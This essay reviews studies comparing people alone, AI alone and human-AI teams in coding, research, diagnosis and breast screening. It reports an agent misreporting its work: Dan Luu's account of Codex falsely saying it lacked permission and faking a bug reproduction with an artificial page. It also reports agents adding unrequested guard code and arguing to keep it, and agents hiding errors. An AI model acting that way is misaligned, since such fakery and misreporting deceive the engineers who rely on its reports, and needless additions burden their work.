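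RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on retraining and similar programmes, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). It has a stake in the report's findings because its work is easier to justify if AI is displacing people. The report's caution about other causes makes this less of a worry.

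The shortfall fits the low-elasticity column of the table for Coey's model. Axios's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reported that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services had lost jobs since late 2022 while their output kept growing. These sectors together produce more than 40% of US GDP. Their output per worker must have grown faster than their sales. But AI, better management or the departure of workers the companies hadn't needed could have caused this, so it doesn't show that AI has removed a bottleneck.

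Figures for beginners are more informative because they differ between industries. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. The drop is small, since a share that normally stood at 20% would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. It is also what one would expect if AI took over routine tasks first. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows that automation can preserve a senior job while eliminating the junior one that used to supply it with routine work.

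In software, the drop was much larger but began earlier. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of development jobs asking for three years' experience or less fell from 43% to 28%, according to Burning Glass data published by MyPerfectResume, which sells help with job applications. Language models could write useful code only in the last part of that period, so employers must have had other reasons too.

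If the trend continues, it could undo some of the protection that the O-ring model predicts for experienced engineers. They become more valuable as agents take over the simpler tasks, but they developed their judgement partly by doing those tasks. Companies that hire few beginners now may have too few experienced engineers in ten years, unless agents can do the senior work by then.

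## Whether a person still improves the result in software engineering

Whether agents can take over senior engineering work depends on whether experienced engineers still improve the agents' output. To test whether engineers and agents do better together than either does alone, researchers would give the same tasks to engineers without AI, to agents without people, and to engineers working with agents. Marmorstein expects programmers to keep their jobs as long as such teams outperform agents alone, but without this test it is hard to say whether the teams still do.

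Researchers seldom compare engineers working with AI agents to agents working alone. Trials usually compare engineers who have AI with engineers who don't, while benchmarks usually test agents without human help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, criticize their field for focusing too much on what agents can do alone. They want researchers to measure how well an agent understands what a user meant, how it responds to correction, and how accurately people can judge its output. However, they assume that agents should augment people instead of replacing them, and they don't compare teams with lone agents themselves.

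### Experiments with an agent working alone

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared people working alone, an AI working alone, and the two together. Forty-five computing students and recent graduates each attempted two programming tasks by hand and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They had up to an hour for each attempt, and hidden tests determined whether the solution passed. Copilot also attempted 450 tasks of the same types by itself, running Claude Sonnet 4, a widely used model in July 2025.

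| Who did the work | Easy tasks passed | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 36.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 18.9% |
| Agent alone | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Student with agent | 43.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 31.1% |

The students passed 17 of 90 attempts by hand and 28 of 90 with the agent. That is a synergy of 12 percentage points.

But Luo and colleagues had chosen tasks that agents would fail. They took ordinary programming problems and added vague requirements, diagrams or old code with little documentation. They kept a type of task only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most 5% of trial versions and no other leading model solved more than 10%. The agent's near-zero score therefore reflects this selection, and the experiment can't show how common such tasks are in real work.

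This result is better evidence that a partner can help even if it almost always fails alone. About half of the students adopted a fundamentally different approach that the agent had suggested, so the agent contributed ideas as well as writing code. The result is also old. Luo and colleagues describe the need for a person as "model-relative" and expect better agents to solve some of the tasks without help. They released the tasks, so somebody could repeat the agent's part of the experiment with current models.

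*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person improves an agent's work by directing it. The task was to write code that draws a copy of an animal picture. GPT-5 wrote all the code, over 15 rounds. In each round, either a person or GPT-5 looked at the original picture, chose the better of the last two drawings and wrote an instruction for improving it. Other people then rated how closely the drawings matched the original.

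After one round, the drawings made from people's instructions and those made from GPT-5's were about equally good. Over the remaining rounds, the ratings rose by 23% when people gave the instructions and fell when GPT-5 did. People wrote about 18 words at a time and GPT-5 wrote about 755, but limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't solve the problem.

GPT-5 was also a poor judge of the results. It rated its own drawings about as highly as those that people had directed. That may explain the decline, because an agent that can't detect whether its work is improving has no basis for changing direction. Good tests give a coding agent that feedback, so the finding applies most directly to work that people judge by eye, such as the layout of a web page.

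The best division of roles was for people to write the instructions and GPT-5 to choose between versions. This gives some reason to doubt that engineers will remain as reviewers of what agents produce, although choosing between two drawings of a cat is much easier than reviewing a change to a payment system.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known trial of AI in programming shows how badly people can misjudge their own results, though it did not test an AI agent working alone. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can use, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked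 on their projects for five years on average.

Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. Most of those who could used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. There were 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. The researchers estimated

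S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and found S = 0.19. A job that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had expected savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. Unlike the player in the invented chess example, who scored better with the engine than alone, these developers were not faster with AI.

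The developers knew their code very well and the projects had strict standards, which made it harder for the AI to help. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to other programmers or to later models.

METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) separately tested agents of the same period working alone on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that did its main job but had too few tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was badly written. METR reviewed 15 of these contributions by hand and found none that a project could accept unchanged. It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one, or 26 minutes if the code had already passed the project's own tests.

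A person could clearly improve those agents' work. But if the agents' code wasn't good enough alone and using them slowed the developers down, the best arrangement for these projects in early 2025 was probably a developer working without an agent. Work on this kind of software had not yet reached a centaur phase, because the agents were still too weak to help the developers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results so far in a February 2026 update.

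| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks the coin flip had assigned to manual work. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI now saves more time than the table suggests, because the missing tasks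 are probably those where AI helps most.

This problem will get worse for studies of augmentation, because they need people to work without the machine, which programmers are increasingly unwilling to do, though chess players still do it willingly. A test of whether people improve on a strong agent is easier to run in this respect, because it can compare the agent alone with an engineer who uses it, so nobody has to give up AI. METR's plans include shorter and better-paid trials, but the trials it describes still compare people with and without AI, and it evaluates agents working alone separately.

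In the meantime, METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) separated speed from value because people may use AI to quickly do things that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

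### Experienced and inexperienced coders

AI may help some programmers much more than others. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that those with AI tools finished about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. Engineers who normally spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI. This suggests that the tools help skilled programmers more, at least if people who code more are better at it.

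Earlier studies that Becker and colleagues review mostly found instead that less experienced workers gained the most. Both findings could be true, since beginners gain a lot when the AI supplies something they couldn't write, and experts gain when the hard part is judging what it supplies. Wang, Yang and their co-authors cite a 2026 survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest gains and the most trouble reviewing the agents' code.

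In a July 2026 post quoted in emschwartz.me's *Notes from the AI Coding Transition*, Goedecke argues that expertise matters. He read a conversation between ChatGPT and the mathematician Terence Tao about a recent discovery, and thought he couldn't have got as much out of the same model however long he tried. This is an example of how much the person directing a model can matter. But it compares two people using the same AI, like the centaur games in which some players did consistently better than others, so it doesn't show whether a model working alone would match Tao's results or fall far short of them.

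### From writing code to directing it

Claude now writes nearly all of Anthropic's code. In February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent Claude Code, Claude's share was in the low single digits. By May 2026 it was above 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In documents filed before its stock market listing, Anthropic reported a share of over 90% for September, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In the same documents, it reported that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The company had reported a factor of eight for the second quarter.

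Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what such figures mean for useful output. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula in which output rises by a factor

U = M^β

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of working time that people used to spend on coding. If β is one half, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa's own best estimate is slightly lower, about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

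He gives two main reasons the code may be worth less than it seems. Agents use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many. People also ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an interactive diagram of a project's tasks. The formula gives 6.7 for a factor of 45. Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to have become more than twice as productive from one quarter to the next, so much of the extra code probably had little value, unless the company changed how it counts.

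None of these figures show what engineers add to Claude's work. Anthropic's estimates for its own research are more informative because they describe how people and the model divide the work. Claude "led" 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from almost none in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). About 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large parts under close direction. People therefore still set the tasks and supervise them, but Anthropic hasn't said how much worse the results would be if they stopped. Outsiders can't check the estimate, although the company has urged other developers to publish figures using a common method.

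Projects that copy an existing program show more clearly what is left for people to do. Fowler describes a May 2026 meeting of software developers, where one group had used AI to make a working copy of a compiler for the old business language Cobol in three days. The copy had 70,000 lines of Rust code.

Someone reading all the code in three eight-hour days would have had little more than a second per line. Engineers can instead compare the copy's output with the original's, as Anthropic's engineers could when Claude moved to new chips. Fowler stresses the value of good regression tests, which check that a program still does what it did before. He notes that a team can also create tests by observing the existing program.

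Fowler's colleagues used to discourage faithful copies of older systems. They cite a 2014 report that users ignored half the features of such systems, so a perfect copy would include many features that nobody uses. Someone at the meeting argued that copying first now makes sense because it takes so little work, provided the team then improves the result. Comparing the new program with the old one can show that a feature still works but not whether anyone wants it, so engineers contribute something the tests can't when they decide what to drop.

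### Whether models choose experiments better than experts

If agents write the code, people might keep the job of deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. Either a human expert or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent always ran the experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor.

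The researchers recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. The main measure was

compute multiplier = computation the expert needed ÷ computation the model needed

for both to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model 10, the multiplier is 2.

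Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of the computation they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. Models have recently improved more in how fast they reach a given result than in how good a result they can reach.

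This is strong evidence against the idea that people must stay involved in a task just because it requires judgement. The experts did not stand out for originality either. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify how new the submitted ideas were, and it found no truly new component in any of the experts' submissions or the 540 model submissions.

The experts were still better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A person working with the model could have it repeat experiments this way, but adding one line to its instructions could achieve the same thing.

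Hiding the scoring rule made a bigger difference. Models could normally see how well each attempt had done on practice data. When the researchers removed this information from four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts weren't tested without scores, so it isn't clear that people would have coped better. Still, the drop fits the argument that models have the greatest advantage where success is easy to measure. The study also doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving.

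TasteVal measured experts and AI separately but not as a team, because the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An expert who saw Opus 5.5's proposals might have improved them or made them worse, as a grandmaster can by overriding Stockfish. Adding such a team to the study would take fairly little work, since the tasks, scoring and coding agent already exist.

### What engineers think they still add

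Without such tests, much of the debate rests on engineers' own experience. In his August 2026 essay, Goedecke asks what an engineer does that an AI subscription at about $100 a month would not. He doubts that moving to harder kinds of programming will protect anyone for long, because models keep getting better at those. So he looks for skills that models haven't improved at, and settles on knowing a codebase well and communicating about it.

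Knowing the codebase helps only if the engineer acts on that knowledge. Goedecke describes agents that become stuck on an unlikely risk and keep adding code to guard against it, or produce persuasive arguments for keeping that code. An engineer has to be confident enough to reject the code and ask for something simpler. A chess player who overrides the computer does the same thing and runs the same risk of being wrong. An engineer who is confident but wrong will remove protection the program needs.

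Goedecke himself had raised an objection a month earlier, in another post quoted on emschwartz.me. He argued that in a large enough codebase everyone works from a partly mistaken idea of how it fits together. Models make it harder to form a detailed understanding but much quicker to form a rough one. If so, a newcomer with an agent may soon match much of a long-serving engineer's knowledge. The long-serving engineer would still know more about what the code doesn't record, such as which failures customers have put up with.

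Programmer Dan Luu tells a story in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026) that makes a good case for keeping a person involved. In 2025, he asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find which change had introduced a bug. It named several changes that couldn't have caused it, then a plausible one, which it said it had confirmed with a test. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the real program. Codex falsely replied that it didn't have permission, but offered a video made in a simpler environment. That video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu thought something seemed wrong, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that Codex had built an artificial page to fake the result.

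A person caught an error that the agent's own evidence hid. Luu still concluded that he should use more agents, and he is comfortable releasing code that nobody has read. His confidence comes from a chip company called Centaur, unrelated to centaur chess, which had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and a thousand computers constantly generating and running random tests. Engineers reviewed one another's work only when somebody asked, yet by his account the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

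Luu says the method has worked on every kind of software that people said it wouldn't suit. Their usual objection is that software differs too much from chips. His claim is one engineer's testimony, without published counts, but others who tried random testing on his advice also found bugs quickly.

His account supports human involvement more than his views on review suggest. He finds that agents write poor tests by default, and that even their random tests miss basic cases unless someone directs them well. He hasn't managed to build a process that keeps improving the tests without information from people or from how the released program performs. On this evidence, an engineer can stop reading code but still has to work out how to catch the agent's mistakes.

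Luu is more hopeful than Goedecke about letting agents check each other. He reports far fewer false alarms when several agents independently check a suspected bug, especially if he tells some of them to be contrary. They may both be right, because they are describing different questions. An agent can test whether a bug occurs by running the program, but whether a safeguard is worth three thousand extra lines depends on what the company is willing to risk.

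Ewerlöf takes the strongest position for human involvement. He argues that most of the cost of software has always come from keeping a program reliable, secure and able to grow, rather than from writing the code. An agent that runs code and responds to the error messages will keep going until it has solved or hidden most of the errors. He thinks people can leave code unread only in a few cases, such as personal tools, prototypes and one-off jobs where they can check the results. Elsewhere, the time they spend understanding the code should depend on how much harm a failure could do, how far it could spread and how soon someone would notice.

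The link to risk is persuasive, but Ewerlöf goes too far when he says that coding is one of the last things language models will take over. He reasons that code has to be logically correct, so a computer will reject mistakes that might pass unnoticed in an essay. But the same checking is also why developers can train models so effectively on code, and why agents can correct themselves. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, objects to the demand that people read the code. In a July post quoted on emschwartz.me, he writes that for someone who controls a program's ideas, looking at the code is "suboptimal and often pointless". His argument is more convincing for a programmer of his experience, who can tell when an idea has gone wrong, than for someone who has never built a database.

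### When code review is worth the time

The arithmetic for overriding a chess engine can help decide when an engineer should review an agent's code. Rejecting a change is like overriding an engine's move, so it helps only if the reviewer is right often enough to make up for the good changes they reject by mistake.

Data from METR (2026) give a rough idea of how often reviewers are right. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into open-source projects, reviewed 296 changes written by agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, often because the code didn't fix the problem. METR also mixed in human-written changes known to be good, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them, according to LeadDev.

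Suppose the maintainers were equally strict with good changes by agents and caught every bad one. Out of 100 changes that passed the tests, about 26 would be bad. The maintainers would reject all 26, along with 24 of the 74 good ones, so 52% of their rejections would be right. If they missed some bad changes, there must have been more than 26, and a larger share of their rejections would be right.

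A chess player who was right 52% of the time would make the result worse in the earlier example, where breaking even required being right 71% of the time. A code reviewer can be wrong more often, because wrongly rejecting a change usually causes only some delay and rework. If catching a fault saves ten hours and a mistaken rejection wastes one, the reviewer breaks even when 1/(10 + 1) of rejections, or about 9%, are correct.

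However, reviewers also have to read the changes that turn out to be fine. In a hypothetical company, reviewers take half an hour to read each change. They catch 60% of serious faults and wrongly send back 10% of good changes, which loses an hour each time. The table shows how many hours they save or waste over 1,000 changes.

| Changes with a serious fault | Hours lost if a fault gets through | Net effect of reviewing everything |
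|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 620 hours saved |
| 50 | 10 | 295 hours wasted |
| 50 | 100 | 2,405 hours saved |
| 5 | 100 | 300 hours wasted |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2,400 hours saved |

As agents make fewer mistakes, reviewing everything first stops being worthwhile where faults do little damage. Ewerlöf argues that it remains worthwhile for much longer where a single fault can be very expensive. A bad move in a chess game can lose at most one point, but the loss from a fault in banking software has no such limit. But if Luu is right that an engineer could catch more faults by spending those 500 hours on random tests, reading the code would be the wrong choice even in the rows that show a saving.

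The table also leaves out the backlog of changes waiting for review. An engineer who needs half an hour per change can read 16 in a day, while a group of agents may produce hundreds. The company must then slow the agents down or let some changes through unread. Willison admitted in May, in a post quoted on emschwartz.me, that he no longer reviewed every line, even in software that people relied on. He worried that each time an agent succeeded, he would become more likely to trust one at the wrong moment.

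Reviewers can do better by choosing what to read. The fourth row has five faults among 1,000 changes. If an engineer can pick out the 100 riskiest changes, and these contain four of the five faults, reviewing only those saves about 180 hours, whereas reviewing everything wastes 300. To choose well, the engineer needs to know where the program is fragile and what the company must keep working, which is the kind of familiarity Goedecke recommends. An agent with good records of past failures might learn to make the same selection.

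## Whether a person still improves the result in medicine, forecasting and mathematics

Researchers have seldom compared engineers alone, agents alone and the two together on the same work, but they have made this kind of comparison for many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. Most of the AI systems were older types that classify or predict but don't write.

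To compare results across tasks, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (team's average score − comparison score) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also corrects slightly for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, g = 0.5 means the team scored 5 points higher.

| Team compared with | Average g |
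|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two working alone did better still. Adding the AI improved the result when the person was the stronger of the two, but adding the person made it worse when the AI was stronger.

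Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by one research group, which gave people the same kind of help on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

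A rough calculation supports them. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 12% of the hotel reviews (0.45 × 0.27) and 5% of the birds (0.19 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would then have scored 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The teams came fairly close to 95% with birds. With hotel reviews, people probably knew the right answer for many of the reviews the AI got wrong, but they couldn't tell which ones those were.

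In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the −0.54 figure is mostly evidence about that arrangement. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

Synergy also depended on the kind of task. It averaged −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The +0.19 came from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two averages was statistically significant. Creating something often requires both an idea and a lot of routine work, so the person and the computer can each do part of it.

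### What later reviews add

The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies, extracts the results and updates the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results up to October 2026 for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. These results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35. Without the most unusual experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

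Generative AI therefore hasn't made synergy the normal result, at least in published experiments. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new review, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI working alone, and those may involve unusual tasks. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months to appear, so many of the models in it were probably out of date by October.

Using AI agents for the review adds some uncertainty. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 83% of a sample of decisions about which papers to include. It found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked, and the authors checked equally small samples.

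Synergy was higher in experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI, which agrees with the three earlier experiments. But the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

People may also get better at working with AI if they find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the data from the 2024 review and found signs of more synergy when people saw both the AI's explanations and the correct answers to earlier questions. Centaur chess players had this kind of feedback after every game, and the best of them spent years learning their engines' faults. But an emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether the diagnosis was right.

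### Trials of diagnosis

Three trials compared doctors, doctors with AI and AI alone on written cases. In the earliest, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty doctors worked through difficult cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, GPT-4 made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 alone scored much higher. The trial didn't test why. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

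In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. They gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 with special instructions and the same cases that Goh and colleagues had used. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

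The most recent of the three used a stronger model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases that included images. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could change their answer.

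| Trial | Model | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The AI alone has the highest score in every row, though scores aren't comparable between rows because the kidney trial counted correct diagnoses and the other two graded the doctors' reasoning. In the second trial, the gap between the AI and the teams was small enough to be chance, so the improved procedure may have removed the loss, but the trial gave no sign that the doctors improved on the AI.

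In the kidney trial, where the source of the loss is clearest, doctors often trusted the AI too little and rarely trusted it too much. Of the 178 answers that doctors first got wrong and GPT-5 got right, the doctors corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. To improve on GPT-5's 77%, the doctors would have had to tell its right suggestions from its wrong ones, but they had trouble recognising the right ones.

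Asking doctors to commit to an answer first may have made this worse. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, likewise found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together. It also found that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and that teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

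The AI's analysis was also less independent when the doctor went first. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases and found that the AI's supposedly separate analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes.

Other recent studies compare AI only with doctors working alone. A 2026 study in *Science* tested a model on real emergency cases. Using the information available when patients first arrived, the model scored 67% and two senior doctors scored 50% to 55%, according to allenlimd in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. The same writer objects to the study's more famous result, in which the model scored 89% on managing patients and doctors scored 34%. The scoring gave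 credit for each of 22 items and didn't penalize unnecessary tests, so a model could do well by listing everything. That is a good reason to discount the 89%, but it doesn't affect the emergency result.

Adam Rodman, who worked on the study, told NPR that the model would probably have done worse with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that in two other studies, published in *Nature*, AI systems matched or beat doctors in simulated cases even though both systems ran on outdated models.

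### The argument that doctors will make AI worse

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks, including taking a patient's history, diagnosing and choosing tests. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they write, a doctor who corrects it will probably do more harm than good. They expect AI to be ready to do some tasks without a doctor by 2030.

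*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) gives two reasons why a doctor supervising AI would do harm. The first is that people, especially experts, tend to reject a program's advice even when they know it is more accurate than they are. The second is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to supervise it. The essay also cites chess, saying that engines alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams by 2017. That date is reasonable because it falls between the likely dates for faster games and for correspondence chess.

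In *The parallel evolution of computer chess and AI in health care* (2025), a doctor writing for the medical website KevinMD used the same history to reach a different conclusion. The doctor accepts that AI will outthink physicians but wants them to remain the "final arbiters" of treatment. If the chess comparison holds, that arrangement would eventually make the decisions worse, so it needs a justification other than accuracy.

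The essay's argument is strong for diagnosis from written cases but weaker for medical care as a whole. In one comparison it cites, the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. One author runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI, so both would profit if they were right.

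The physician Sumant Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable steps doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 9,691 patients in the trial saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's basic care. Officers with AI help wrote better notes and more suitable treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers didn't have AI.

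After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated 23% lower odds of failure with AI, but the true effect could be from 45% lower to 8% higher. Almost everyone recovered in both groups, so even a useful tool could have improved outcomes only slightly. The result is a good reason to measure patients' health, but it isn't evidence that better diagnosis makes no difference.

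Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts from the trial and judged 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. This supports Emanuel's point about rejected advice, but the trial had no group in which AI worked alone. Such a group would be hard to arrange because somebody still has to examine the patient.

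John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that doctors have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. This is an argument about what patients want, so it could be right even if the model's diagnosis were more accurate than a doctor's.

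### Breast screening

Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors (summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?*, 2026). The largest trial in this field, in Sweden, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026).

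In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program first estimated the risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* explains. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the rest were diagnosed between screenings. Both groups had the same rate of false alarms, and the AI group needed fewer readings. Slightly fewer women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per thousand compared with 1.76), but that difference could be due to chance.

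This is very good evidence of augmentation, but not a test of AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. A program working alone might have found either more or fewer than 80.5% of the cancers, and it might have called back many more healthy women. To measure synergy, researchers would also need to record which women the program would have called back by itself and follow all of them to see who had cancer.

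An earlier study in Stockholm has a similar limit. One radiologist with AI detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250 among the same women, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. That makes AI a good replacement for the second radiologist, but it doesn't show whether the first is still necessary.

A Spanish trial came closer to testing this by letting AI clear some women without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the mammograms of all 31,301 women. The same mammograms also went through a second procedure, in which the program classified low-risk ones as normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to an abstract on cancer.fr.

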